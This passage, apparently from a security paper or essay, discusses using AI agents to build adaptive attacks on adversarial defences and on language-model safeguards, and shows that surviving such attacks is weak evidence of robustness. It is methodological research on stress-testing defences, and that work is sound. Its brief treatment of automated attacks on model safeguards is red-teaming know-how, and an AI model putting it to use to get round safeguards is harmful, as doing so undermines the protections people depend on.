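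Tramèr and colleagues took the opposite position in 2020, writing that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of the defences they broke. At the time, automation meant a fixed collection of attacks such as AutoAttack. An agent that reads the code and writes a new attack is doing a form of the adaptation they had in mind. Tramèr and Carlini both helped build *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. The results so far refute the strict version of the claim, since agents broke some real defences, but they support a weaker version, since most of those defences survived every agent.

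Researchers are having the same discussion about safeguards for language models. *Claudini* (2026) argues that attacks developed by AI agents should be the minimum test. *APEX* (2026) reports that one automated attack added little pressure, but limits that finding to the attack and model it tried.

The main danger is that designers and reviewers will treat the minimum as sufficient. Suppose that nine out of ten new defences are breakable and that an agent breaks four in ten of those. Among the defences that survive the agent, the share that is breakable is

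$$\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.9\times0.6+0.1}\approx84\%.$$

In this invented example, surviving the test lowers the chance of a hidden weakness only from 90 to 84 percent. If agents improve until they break nine in ten of the breakable defences, the share among the survivors falls to 47 percent, so survival would still be a poor reason to trust any one of them. The requirement therefore makes sense as a way to reject defences, but not to approve them. A designer whose defence survives should report how far the agent got, because an agent that never managed to run the code has not tested the defence.
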